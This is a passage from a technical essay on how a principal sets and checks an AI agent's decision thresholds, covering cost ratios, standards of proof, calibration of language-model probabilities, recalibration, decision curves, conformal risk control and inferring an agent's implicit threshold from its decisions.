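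If the person's costs are fixed, the total cost falls as the setting approaches the person's best threshold and rises beyond it, so each further comparison between two settings narrows the range where the best one could be. Hiranandani and colleagues use this to run a binary search, which repeatedly halves the remaining range. They prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, that no method can do fundamentally better, and that the search tolerates some mistaken answers.

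Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try this on people. Ten participants compared pairs of cancer classifiers, shown as charts of what would happen to 100 patients. Each round of four questions halved the range of possible thresholds, so about 20 questions were enough. The resulting thresholds ran from 3% to 36%, which correspond to cost ratios of 31 and 1.8. Afterwards, every participant could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

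Ali and colleagues then showed the participants another 15 random pairs. For nine of the ten people, the elicited ratio predicted more than 85% of their choices. This is encouraging, but the study didn't compare the method with a simpler one, and some random pairs may be so lopsided that almost any ratio predicts the choice. The method can find a preference that someone already has, but it doesn't include a description of how the errors affect patients, which participants said would have made the choices easier.

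Jellema suggests that people improve on their first estimates of the costs by calculating the threshold those costs imply and, if it seems unreasonable, reconsidering both the costs and the threshold. Jellema tries this on an imaginary law for detaining repeat violent offenders for up to two years. If a missed offender is ten times as bad as a wrongful detention, the threshold is about 10%, which Jellema finds far too low. The tenfold figure came from a remark about detaining people for three days to prevent a killing. If a wrongful detention is instead 70% as bad as a missed offender, and a correct detention is half as bad as a wrongful one, the threshold rises to about 52%.

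People may adjust the costs until they get the threshold they already wanted. Jellema replies that critics can at least see the assumptions and challenge them, which they couldn't do if the principal had simply told the agent to isolate a server when an intrusion is "likely". Jellema cites a survey in which judges put the standard for short-term psychiatric detention anywhere from 1% to 56%, and a study in which the instructions "very likely" and "extremely likely" produced essentially the same verdicts.

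### What Blackstone's ratio implies

The best-known statement of a tolerance for error comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Anyone who accepts that reading should also accept that if 1,100 defendants were each 91% likely to be guilty, the jury would convict them all, including about 100 innocent people.

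A 91% threshold doesn't guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, though many people read Blackstone as promising that ratio. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that the threshold can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty. Suppose 900 defendants are 95% likely to be guilty and 100 are 20% likely. The jury convicts the 900, of whom 45 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom 20 are guilty, so wrongful convictions outnumber wrongful acquittals. If all 1,000 defendants were 90% likely to be guilty, the jury would acquit everyone, including 900 guilty people. For a principal, asking for a certain ratio of errors is therefore different from stating a ratio of costs.

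Even as a statement about costs, the slogan is incomplete, because each error has to be measured against the correct decision in the same case, as with the server. Jellema repeats an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist that gives a true conviction a value of 1, a true acquittal 0, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. These values keep the ten-to-one ratio between the two errors, but a false conviction is 10 worse than the correct verdict and a false acquittal is 2 worse, so the threshold is 10 / 12, or 83%. Other reasonable values for correct verdicts give thresholds from 55% to 95%.

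Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, note that American courts refuse to define reasonable doubt but readily endorse exact ratios of this kind. They propose giving juries the ratios as percentages. But jurors may not share the ratio. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that in surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, 63% considered the two errors equally harmful. For respondents who also value the two correct verdicts equally, that implies a threshold of 50%.

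These attitudes correlate with verdicts. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett, 2023) describes a study in which 58% of the people who most wanted to avoid false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions. Both groups had the same evidence. In a later experiment, according to the Wilson Center, a defence lawyer's reminder of Blackstone's principle didn't change the verdicts of jurors inclined to convict.

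### When the costs are uncertain

A principal may know the cost of isolation but not the damage an intruder would do. Suppose isolation costs $20,000, and there is a 90% chance the damage would be $200,000 and a 10% chance it would be $2.2 million. The expected damage is $400,000, so the threshold is still 5%. Using only the most likely figure, $200,000, would wrongly give 10%, and averaging the thresholds for the two figures, weighted by their probabilities, would wrongly give 9.1%.

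Only the expected cost matters here because the agent has to decide before learning the true cost, and it can't tell from the signs of an intruder how much damage that intruder would do. If more dangerous intruders leave fainter traces, the agent should expect more damage when the signs are faint. If someone can tell the agent the true cost, asking may be worthwhile. At a 5% probability of an intruder, an agent that knows the damage would isolate only if the damage would be high. This lowers the average cost from 20 to 11, so the answer is worth up to 9.

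An agent can also report the point at which its decision would change. Suzuki (2022), in *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates*, recommends this for public policies whose costs are hard to measure. A researcher would report that a policy is worthwhile if it costs up to, for example, 43% as much as the event it is meant to prevent, rather than call the policy effective. An agent that sees a 9% chance of an intrusion could tell its principal that isolation is worthwhile if the intrusion would cost more than about $222,000. A principal who is sure the damage would be between $300,000 and $2 million can then decide without a more precise estimate.

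Sometimes the principal knows only the range of possible damage, not which figure is more likely. One approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, which Suzuki credits to Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov in their work on choosing treatments. If the damage is 200 or 2,200 and the probability of an intruder is 3%, leaving the server running costs 6 or 66 on average, while isolating it costs 20. Isolation therefore has a regret of at most 14, and leaving the server running has a regret of up to 46, so the agent should isolate the server. An agent that expected damage of 400 would leave it running, because that would cost only 12 on average.

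If the agent must choose one action, this rule treats the damage as the midpoint of the range, 1,200, and puts the threshold at 1.7%. If the agent can treat similar servers differently, isolating about 77% of those at 3% reduces the largest regret to about 11. The share it isolates then rises gradually from none at 0.9% to all at 10%, so there is no single threshold.

Minimax regret doesn't require a principal to invent probabilities, but it depends heavily on the ends of the range. Raising the worst case from 2,200 to 10,000 lowers the threshold from 1.7% to 0.4%, even if nobody thinks such an intrusion is likely. When a principal has any idea how likely the worst case is, minimizing expected cost makes better use of that knowledge.

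### Risk aversion

An agent that minimizes expected cost treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as no worse than a certain loss of $10,000. Many principals would disagree, particularly if the larger loss could bankrupt them. *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion* (Hupman, 2022) finds that risk aversion can move the best threshold in either direction, so it isn't always a reason for an agent to act sooner.

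The direction depends on which action is the bigger gamble. Suppose a principal gives a loss of x a weight of e^(x/200) − 1, so that a loss of 20 has a weight of 0.105, a loss of 400 a weight of 6.4 and a loss of 1,000 a weight of 147. An intrusion costs 400, and isolation prevents all of it. The cost of isolation averages 20 in each row, but in the last two it varies, because isolation sometimes takes down a service that customers rely on:

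| Cost of isolation | Threshold if risk neutral | Threshold if risk averse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 every time | 5% | 1.6% |
| 400 with 5% probability, otherwise 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 with 2% probability, otherwise 0 | 5% | 46% |

When isolation has a fixed cost, it works like insurance, and a risk-averse principal chooses it sooner. When isolation could itself cause a disaster, the same principal waits until an intrusion is far more likely. An agent told only to be cautious therefore can't know whether to raise or lower its threshold.

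In Hupman's model, the risk-averse threshold depends on the cost ratio and the share of real cases, but not on the size of the costs. With the weights above, the size matters too. A company that could easily absorb a loss of $1 million has little reason to weight it so heavily, and one that makes thousands of separate decisions can expect most of the chance variation in its losses to average out. That second company has more reason for caution when one fault could isolate all its servers at once.

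### The claims of people wrongly blocked

Isolating a healthy server harms people only indirectly, but freezing an honest customer's account can leave that person unable to pay rent. Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the customer $2,000, while freezing a fraudster's account saves 500 other customers $5 each, or $2,500 in total. The threshold is 2,000 / 4,500, or 44%, so an agent that minimises total cost would freeze some accounts that are more likely to be honest than fraudulent. An honest customer could object that none of the 500 had more than $5 at stake, and that adding up their small losses doesn't justify imposing a large one on someone who did nothing wrong.

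The objection still applies when the probability is high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a case in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people think this isn't enough to convict any of them, because the evidence doesn't single anyone out. An agent that freezes an account only because it resembles fraudulent ones treats the account's owner similarly. One reply is that this reaction is a bias, since eyewitnesses and other traditional kinds of evidence are often less reliable than statistics. Another is that a bank's freeze is a temporary restriction, not a criminal punishment. But the customer still loses access to the money, and may have had no way to avoid suspicion.

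A principal could respond by giving wrongful freezes a higher cost. Counting each one at ten times the customer's loss raises the threshold from 44% to 89%. This protects more honest customers, but it doesn't answer the objection to adding up small losses. With enough other customers, their combined losses would again justify freezing the account of someone who is probably honest.

A principal can address that objection more directly with constraints. It can forbid the agent to freeze an account because of group statistics alone, or require it to check the customer's own history first. It can also require the mildest measure that will work, such as holding one payment instead of freezing the account. Scurich and John note that almost all American jurisdictions have a rule of this kind for restraining psychiatric patients, but that the statutes don't say which measures are the least restrictive.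 A principal would need to give its agent a list of measures ordered by severity. With any of these constraints, some frauds will succeed that the agent could have stopped.

Compensation repays the customer and makes the bank bear the cost of its mistakes. It works only if someone discovers the mistake, and a later payment may not make up for an eviction.

Appeals help find mistakes and shorten the harm they cause. Jellema similarly argues that regular reviews make wrongful preventive detention less harmful. But if a quick appeal reduces the cost of a wrongful freeze from $2,000 to $300, the cost-minimising threshold falls from 44% to 11%, and the agent will freeze many more honest customers' accounts, each for a shorter time. A principal that offers appeals for fairness should therefore consider keeping the old threshold.

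### Whose costs count

A patient deciding about a cancer scan faces both the false alarms and the missed cancers, so the patient's own trade-off is a natural guide. In the bowel-cancer study, patients accepted a drop in specificity more than three times as large as professionals did, so a hospital that relied on its staff's views would have allowed fewer false alarms than its patients were willing to accept. With psychiatric restraints, the patient suffers from a wrongful restraint, but staff and other patients may suffer from a failure to restrain. Scurich and John argue that restraining a patient when in doubt is reasonable from a clinician's point of view, so they don't want clinicians to set the standard alone.

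One proposal is to give each group's trade-off a weight and combine them into one threshold. Even with equal weights, the result depends heavily on how they are combined. Setting the harm of a wrongful restraint at 1 and averaging the two groups' ratings of a failure to restrain gives a threshold of 22%. Setting the harm of a failure to restrain at 1 and averaging their ratings of a wrongful restraint gives 99%. Averaging the two groups' own thresholds gives 56%. The groups therefore need to agree on a common scale, such as money or days of injury, before anyone averages their answers.

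A principal that doesn't bear the costs has a reason to undercount them. Jellema cites legal scholars who would have lawmakers and appeal courts choose the standard of proof, rather than whoever decides each case. For an agent, a regulator could set a minimum cost for each wrongful block, or make the principal pay for the resulting losses so that they appear in its own accounts. Training can teach an agent to notice that a cost is missing from its instructions, but someone with the authority to speak for the people affected must supply the figure.

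## When the agent's probabilities are wrong

A principal can state the right costs and still get the wrong actions, because the agent compares the threshold with its own estimate of the probability. Suppose a server has a 3% chance of being compromised, but the agent estimates 7%. With a threshold of 5%, the agent isolates the server at a cost of $20,000. Leaving it running would have cost $12,000 on average, so the regret is $8,000.

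If the agent had estimated the chance at 4.9%, it would have left the server running and incurred no regret. An agent that estimates the chance at 90% when it is really 30% also incurs no regret, because isolating the server is right at both probabilities. An error causes regret only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

To get the general formula, let q be the true probability and t the threshold. On average, acting costs more than holding back by

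(1 − q) × c_FP − q × c_FN = c_FP − q × (c_FP + c_FN).

Since t is c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), the first term equals t × (c_FP + c_FN), and the difference is (c_FP + c_FN) × (t − q). If q is below t, this is the regret of acting. If q is above t, the difference is negative and its size is the regret of holding back. In both cases

regret of a wrong decision = (c_FP + c_FN) × distance between q and t.

For the server, this is 400 × 2%, or 8. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for any classifier, where q is the share of real cases among all those given a particular estimate.

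Small errors cause little regret. If the agent overestimates every probability by 2 points, it wrongly isolates servers whose true probability is between 3% and 5%, with an average regret of about 4. If it overestimates by 1 point, about half as many servers are affected and the average regret is about 2, so halving the error cuts the total regret to a quarter. Large underestimates can cause much more regret than large overestimates. Wrongly leaving a server running can have a regret of up to 380, while a wrong isolation can't have a regret above 20, because the true probability can't be more than 5 points below the threshold.

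### Why thresholds near zero are hard to check

Very unequal costs push the threshold towards 0 or 1, where one of the two outcomes is rare. Suppose a false positive costs 20 and the principal wants to rule out errors with a regret of more than 8. By the formula, the true probability must then be within 40% of the threshold, which means within 2 points of a 5% threshold but within 0.4 points of a 1% threshold. To establish this with 95% confidence, engineers need to know the outcomes for roughly this many servers with estimates near the threshold:

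| Cost ratio | Threshold | Servers needed | Intruders among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 24 | 12 |
| 19 | 5% | 460 | 23 |
| 99 | 1% | 2,400 | 24 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 24,000 | 24 |

If only one server in 100 gets an estimate near 5%, finding 460 of them requires checking 46,000 servers. Engineers must also find out which of the 460 had intruders, which is hardest for the servers the agent left running.

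Small samples can look more informative than they are. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares prices on the prediction market Polymarket with outcomes for 178 markets, sorted by price into ten groups of 2 to 50. The most striking gaps between price and outcome are mostly in the smallest groups. Pooling the 160 markets priced at 55% or less gives a more reliable comparison, in which 60 events were expected and 50 occurred, but the paper concludes that 178 markets are too few to establish a bias.

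Small errors become visible with far more data. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers $273.6 million of bets on unlikely outcomes, at an average price of 1.17 cents for a contract that pays a dollar. The events happened 0.23 percentage points less often than the prices implied. That error is about a fifth of the price, and it would move an agent's estimate from just below a 1% threshold to just above it.

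### How language models handle small probabilities

An agent built on a language model often gets its probability by asking the model for one. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 real events, three quarters of them in sports. The better models' stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for market prices. The best- and worst-calibrated models differed most on forecasts below 10% and above 90%, where the best-calibrated, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right.

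This is encouraging for an agent with a low threshold, but a group that runs from 0% to 10% can't show whether a model distinguishes 3% from 7%. An average gap of 4 points is also almost as large as the server's threshold.

Models may not use the confidence values that the agent needs. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to classify the sentiment of short texts and state its confidence. It used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. If a model gave 95% as often when judging servers healthy, more than half of its answers would fall exactly on the 5% threshold, and the agent's behaviour in those cases would depend on whether a programmer had written "above 5%" or "5% and above".

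*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in two other models. When they stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five accounted for over 92% of the probability among their most likely answers. A model that reports risk in multiples of five gives no values between 0% and 5%, the range where a principal with a cost ratio of 99 needs precision.

Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer estimates by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by the probability it gave each one. This produced at least 630 different values on each of four datasets, compared with at most 12 before. Engineers therefore have more places to set a cutoff, but calibration hardly changed, so the estimates are no more reliable.

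An agent's probabilities can also depend on how a question is worded. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 often gave an event and its opposite probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. Such an agent might put the chance of an intruder at 4% but the chance of no intruder at 90%, which implies a 10% chance of an intruder. If its threshold for isolating the server were between 4% and 10%, its decision would depend on which question it had asked. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, which cut several measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and also made the forecasts more accurate.

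More capable models don't necessarily forecast extreme outcomes better. According to *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), they detect signs of growth more precisely, so they raise their estimates of how high a quantity could go. This helps when growth does take off, but makes the forecasts worse in the more common cases where it doesn't. Tests that score forecasts at a single conventional cutoff miss the problem, so the paper recommends testing at several extreme cutoffs.

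### When the base rate changes

Estimates calibrated in one place can be wrong in another. Suppose an agent learned its probabilities where 1% of servers had an intruder, and now works where only 0.1% do. It estimates a 9% chance that a server has an intruder, or odds of about 1 to 10. The evidence has therefore multiplied the old starting odds of 1 to 99 by 9.8. With the new starting odds of 1 to 999, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 102, or a 1% chance. An agent that doesn't make this correction isolates the server, with a regret of about 16.

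The agent can also underestimate the probability. If a wave of attacks raises the base rate from 1% to 5%, a server that the agent puts at 2% is really at nearly 10%, and the agent wrongly leaves it running.

Training data often overstate the base rate of a rare event because researchers collect as many examples of it as they can. *Candidacy and Trigger* (2026) describes a model of state collapse trained on 89 cases, of which 29 (33%) were collapses. The real rate over five to ten years is at most a few percent. The paper therefore presents the model's scores as a ranking of countries by risk and warns against reading them as probabilities. An agent can use such a ranking to choose which server to examine first, but not to decide whether to isolate it.

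Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, tested a model called Jev, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and had appeared well calibrated on standard benchmarks. They asked it each week whether the Nasdaq-100 share index would be more than 10% lower four weeks later. A fall that large has followed about 4% of weeks since 1985, but Jev's average forecast was between 16% and 24%, depending on what information it received. An agent with a 5% threshold would have acted on a typical forecast.

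Multiplying the odds in every forecast by a suitable constant brought the average forecast back to the historical rate. The same correction reduced the average calibration error from 10 points to 1.5 on the simpler question of whether the index would fall at all. In a simulated investment strategy, it raised the annual return from 3.1% to 14.5%. The correction removed a harmful bias, but it added no knowledge of when the market would fall. Holding the index fund still returned more, at 15.3%, and no model predicted the direction of the market better than the historical average did.

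The odds calculation assumes that only the frequency of intrusions has changed, and that intruders and healthy servers still look the same as before. Matching the average forecast to a historical rate assumes that the current period is ordinary. During a wave of attacks, the agent's average estimate should be above the historical rate, and this correction would wrongly lower it.

### Why the cases that cross the threshold are often overestimates

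An agent that acts only on its highest estimates can be misled even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose 10,000 servers each have a 2% chance of being compromised and 100 others each have a 10% chance. In each group, the agent's estimate is three times the true chance for one server in ten, zero for two in ten, and correct for the rest, so the average estimate equals the true chance.

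The agent isolates every server it puts above 5%. These include 80 of the servers whose true probability is 10% and 1,000 of those whose true probability is 2%, which it has put at 6%. Only a tenth of all its estimates are too high, but 94% of its estimates for the isolated servers are. It expects to find 70 intruders on these servers and finds 28 on average. The 1,000 wrong isolations have a total regret of $12 million.

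*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value. The chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. Their Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with what is known about options in general. In the example, the agent would learn that servers it puts at 6% are really at 2%, and would leave them running. Estimates corrected this way are calibrated, and the effect disappears.

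Checking one server repeatedly has the same effect as checking many servers. If the agent makes a fresh estimate every hour, with independent errors, and acts the first time one exceeds 5%, a server whose true probability is 2% has a 92% chance of being isolated within a day. The agent should combine the hourly estimates instead of acting on the first high one.

Selection may also have contributed to the errors in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). A model chose open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of solving each one. Its estimates for 87 of them implied about 54 solutions, but it solved at most nine. Giving every problem a 50% chance would have been more accurate. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, which is some help in choosing among them but not in deciding whether the chance of success justifies an attempt.

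### Recalibration

When engineers have past estimates with known outcomes, they can measure how often servers with a given estimate turn out to be compromised. If servers that the agent puts at 9% are compromised 5% of the time, engineers can convert 9% to 5%, or keep the estimates and isolate servers above 9%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that either approach removes all the regret due to miscalibration, provided that higher estimates correspond to higher frequencies.

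The conversion has to be estimated from known outcomes. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, while isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls. Zając and Dyrek found that both methods made Jev's forecasts worse, but their own correction, with one adjustable number, helped. They began fitting the curves with as few as 26 known outcomes, and more flexible curves more easily fit chance patterns.

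A conversion that works for one forecaster may also fail for another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that Platt scaling significantly improved an AI system's forecasts by pushing them towards 0% and 100%. Yuan and colleagues found that the same method made their GPT-5.1 forecasts 1.7% worse on the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome.

A conversion that improves that score could still harm an agent with a low threshold. The AIA system's version raises the odds to the power of about 1.73, which turns a forecast of 5% into 0.6% and one of 15% into about 5%. Most of the benefit came from forecasts nearer the middle of the range. If the original forecasts near the threshold were already calibrated, an agent using this conversion would leave servers running at original forecasts of up to 15%, with a regret of up to 40 per server.

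Engineers can instead focus on improving forecasts in the range that affects the agent's decisions. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) did this for extreme wind speeds in the UK by changing the models' training objective. This made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable. The trade-off is worthwhile for an agent that acts only on extreme winds.

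Recalibration can't separate cases that receive the same estimate. Suppose an agent estimates a 4% chance of an intruder on each of 100 servers, and four of them do have intruders. The estimate is calibrated. But if half the servers are exposed to the internet and have a 7.5% chance, while the rest have a 0.5% chance, the agent should isolate the exposed half. Leaving one of those servers running has a regret of 10. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this hidden variation grouping loss, and show how to estimate whether it is large enough to justify further training. A less demanding option is multicalibration, which checks and corrects the estimates within many overlapping groups.

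A principal with no outcomes to learn from may still know how far off the agent's estimates could be. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives the threshold that minimises the largest possible regret given that limit. For the server, the agent should keep its 5% threshold if its estimates are never off by more than 5 points. If they could be off by 7 points, it should lower the threshold to 3%, and if they could be off by 10, it should isolate every server. In the 10-point case, a server estimated at just below 5% could have a true probability of almost 15%, and leaving it connected would then have a regret of about 40, while a wrong isolation has a regret of at most 20. Like other worst-case rules, this one can increase the average loss when the worst case is unlikely.

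### Decision curves

Engineers can also test the agent's decisions instead of its probabilities. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure for this called net benefit. For a threshold t, it is the number of real cases the agent acts on, minus the number of false positives multiplied by t / (1 − t), all divided by the total number of cases. At a threshold of 5%, the multiplier is 1/19, so 19 false isolations cancel out one intruder caught. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds and compares it with the net benefit of acting on every case and of acting on none.

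Take 10,000 servers, of which 1,000 have a 20% chance of an intruder and 9,000 have a 0.5% chance. One agent reports these figures correctly, a second reports 4% and 0.1%, and a third reports 60% and 8%. All three rank the servers identically, so measures of ranking such as the area under the ROC curve can't tell them apart. Their net benefits, in intruders per 10,000 servers, are:

| Threshold | Correct estimates | Estimates too low | Estimates too high | Isolate every server |
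|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 184 | 184 | 46 | 46 |
| 5% | 158 | 0 | −268 | −268 |
| 10% | 111 | 0 | 111 | −839 |

The agent with low estimates does as well as the one with correct estimates at a threshold of 2%, but it is useless at 5%. The agent with high estimates does as well as the one with correct estimates at 10%, but at 5% it isolates everything and does far more harm than an agent that never acts.

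*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a prostate biopsy model that had a lower net benefit than a biopsy for every man at elevated risk, because the model underestimated the risk of cancer. The paper also warns against using the decision curve to choose the threshold. A principal who picks the threshold at which the agent looks best lets the agent's errors determine how much each kind of mistake counts. The principal should first settle on a reasonable range of thresholds, then check whether the agent beats the simple alternatives throughout it.

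A decision curve still depends on known outcomes and on the base rate in the test data. At very low thresholds, it also depends on only a few intruders, so missing one or two can change which agent looks better.

### Conformal risk control

A principal who has set a limit on errors can enforce it without trusting the agent's probabilities at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with past cases whose outcomes are known and a setting that makes the agent more or less cautious. They choose the least cautious setting for which

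(total loss on the n past cases + largest possible loss on one case) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit.

The extra term allows for the next case being the worst possible. Suppose the agent may miss at most 5% of intrusions, and engineers have records of 99 past ones. Each miss counts as a loss of 1, so the agent can use the highest cutoff that would have missed no more than four, since (4 + 1) / 100 is 5%. With fewer than 19 past intrusions, even a cutoff that missed none would not meet the limit, and the agent would have to isolate every server. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 past intrusions, so this method also needs more data when the limit is stricter.

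The expected share of missed intrusions is then at most 5%, however badly calibrated the agent's scores are, but poor scores lead to more false isolations. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of each intestinal polyp that an image model could miss. They used 1,000 images to choose the setting and 781 others to check it. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.9%.

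The limit holds on average over the possible sets of past cases, so a particular agent can exceed it. With 99 past intrusions, there is about a one in six chance that the agent's true miss rate is above 7%. The miss rate on one kind of server can also be much higher than the average.

The guarantee assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A guarantee that limits missed intrusions still holds if intrusions become more or less common, because the calculation uses only servers that had one. It no longer holds if intruders change their behavior, and an intruder who knows the cutoff has a strong reason to do so. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that aren't exchangeable.

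The method also requires that more caution never increases the loss. Missed intrusions meet this condition, but total cost does not, because isolating more servers eventually costs more than it saves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the principal has set. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for such losses if the procedure that chooses the setting is stable enough. With the original method, the principal has to limit one kind of error and accept the cost ratio that limit implies.

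## How to infer a threshold from an agent's decisions

An agent built on a language model may follow a threshold that nobody chose. Its implicit threshold is the one that best describes its decisions. Suppose an agent isolates a server whenever it reports at least a 5% chance of an intruder. It may weigh a missed intrusion 19 times as heavily as a false isolation, or it may weigh the two errors equally but report 5% when it acts as if the chance were 50%.

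If an agent starts acting when it reports a 5% chance of an intruder, its decisions alone can't show whether it has a high cost ratio, acts on higher odds than it reports, or both. An agent acts when the odds of an intruder multiplied by the cost ratio exceed 1. At 5% the odds are 1 to 19, so a cost ratio of 19 brings the product to exactly 1. A cost ratio of 1 gives the same threshold if the agent acts on odds 19 times as high as the ones it reports. So does any other pair of numbers whose product is 19, such as odds 4.75 times as high and a cost ratio of 4.

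These agents all isolate the same servers and cause the same losses until the principal changes the costs. Suppose the principal says that a missed intrusion is only 4 times as bad as a false isolation, and the agents obey. The agent whose reports match its beliefs now isolates a server when it reports at least a 20% probability of intrusion. The agent that acts on odds 19 times as high as those it reports isolates a server when it reports at least 1.3%.

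To separate beliefs from costs, an observer needs a probability that doesn't come from the decisions. The observer can calculate it from the evidence the agent had or ask the agent for it.

### Inverse decision theory

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse an observer who knows what evidence the decision maker had and what they did, and who calculates the probability of the event given that evidence. Inverse decision theory infers the costs from these. Like Elkan, Laidlaw and Russell show that the cost table reduces to one number, which they scale to equal the threshold.

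If the agent follows a threshold exactly, the observer only has to sort the cases by probability. Suppose the most suspicious server that the agent left running was at 4.2% and the least suspicious one that it isolated was at 5.9%. The threshold is then somewhere between the two, and further decisions help only if they fall inside that gap. To get within a distance ε of the threshold, with at most a chance δ of missing it by more, it is enough to observe

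ln(2/δ) / (density × ε)

decisions, where the density measures how common cases are near the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 5% and the observer wants to estimate it to within 1 percentage point. If 1% of servers have a probability between 4% and 5%, and another 1% between 5% and 6%, density times ε is 1%. For 95% confidence, the observer then needs ln(40) / 0.01, or about 370 decisions. The estimate can be off by more than a point only if at least one of those two bands contains none of the observed servers. With 370 servers, the chance of this is about 2.5% for each band, or about 5% for the two together. If only one server in 1,000 falls in each band, the observer needs about 3,700 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this formula in general by more than a constant factor.

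When every case is clear, the density near the threshold is zero, and no number of decisions is enough to infer the threshold. If an agent sees only servers that are certainly healthy or certainly compromised, it behaves identically with a threshold of 1% or 90%. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, whom nobody would quarantine, however they weigh public health against freedom. People would disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test. Similarly, a principal can learn almost nothing about an agent's threshold from a perfect record on obvious attacks.

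A principal who can choose the test cases needs far fewer of them. If the agent always acts above its threshold and never below it, a binary search like the one for eliciting a principal's costs finds the threshold to within a percentage point in six test cases. But someone has to construct cases whose probabilities are known.

### Agents that ignore evidence or can ask

The observer can also go wrong by using evidence that the agent ignored. Suppose an alarm means a 9% chance of an intruder on servers exposed to the internet and a 3% chance on other servers, and half of the alarms come from each group. An agent that ignores exposure will estimate a 6% chance for every server that raises the alarm, and if its threshold is 5%, it will isolate them all. An observer who accounts for exposure will see the agent isolate servers with a 3% chance of an intruder, and will wrongly conclude that its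 threshold is at most 3%.

If the observer knows what the agent ignores, the correct figure is 6% and the formula above still holds. If the observer must also infer what the agent ignores, the number of decisions needed grows with the square of the precision, so an estimate ten times as precise may take 100 times as many decisions. The inference also requires a technical condition on the alternatives the observer is considering. If the observer knows only that the agent's decisions are close to the best ones, the observer can't determine the threshold exactly, even with unlimited data.

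An agent that can ask for help is also easy to misread. In the earlier example with an analyst who answers immediately, the agent isolates a server without asking only when the probability of an intrusion is above 90%. An observer who overlooked the option of asking would infer that a false isolation is nine times as bad as a missed intrusion, when a missed intrusion is actually 19 times as bad as a false isolation. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) includes such options in the calculation. Its method uses the tests a decision maker orders and when it stops testing to infer separate weights for wrong decisions, missed deadlines and the cost of testing.

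Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that an observer rarely knows the true probabilities. Even an observer who knows them will mistake the agent's errors of judgement for preferences. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model it tested overestimated its chance of succeeding at a task. Suppose such a model accepts a task because it estimates a 70% chance of success, when the true chance is 30%. An observer using the 30% figure would conclude that the model gives little weight to failure.

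### Why the share of correct isolations doesn't reveal the threshold

A principal might try a shortcut and look at how many of the agent's isolations were correct. If 48% of one agent's isolations were correct and 30% of another's, the first appears to demand stronger evidence. It may demand less:

| | Threshold | Servers isolated | Intruders found | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 5% | 100 at 6%, 100 at 90% | 96 | 48% |
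| Second agent | 20% | 100 at 30% | 30 | 30% |

The first agent has the lower threshold, but it guards many obviously compromised servers, which raise its average. Such servers also helped an agent meet a required share of correct isolations. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality because the threshold depends only on marginal cases, those in which the agent only just acts.

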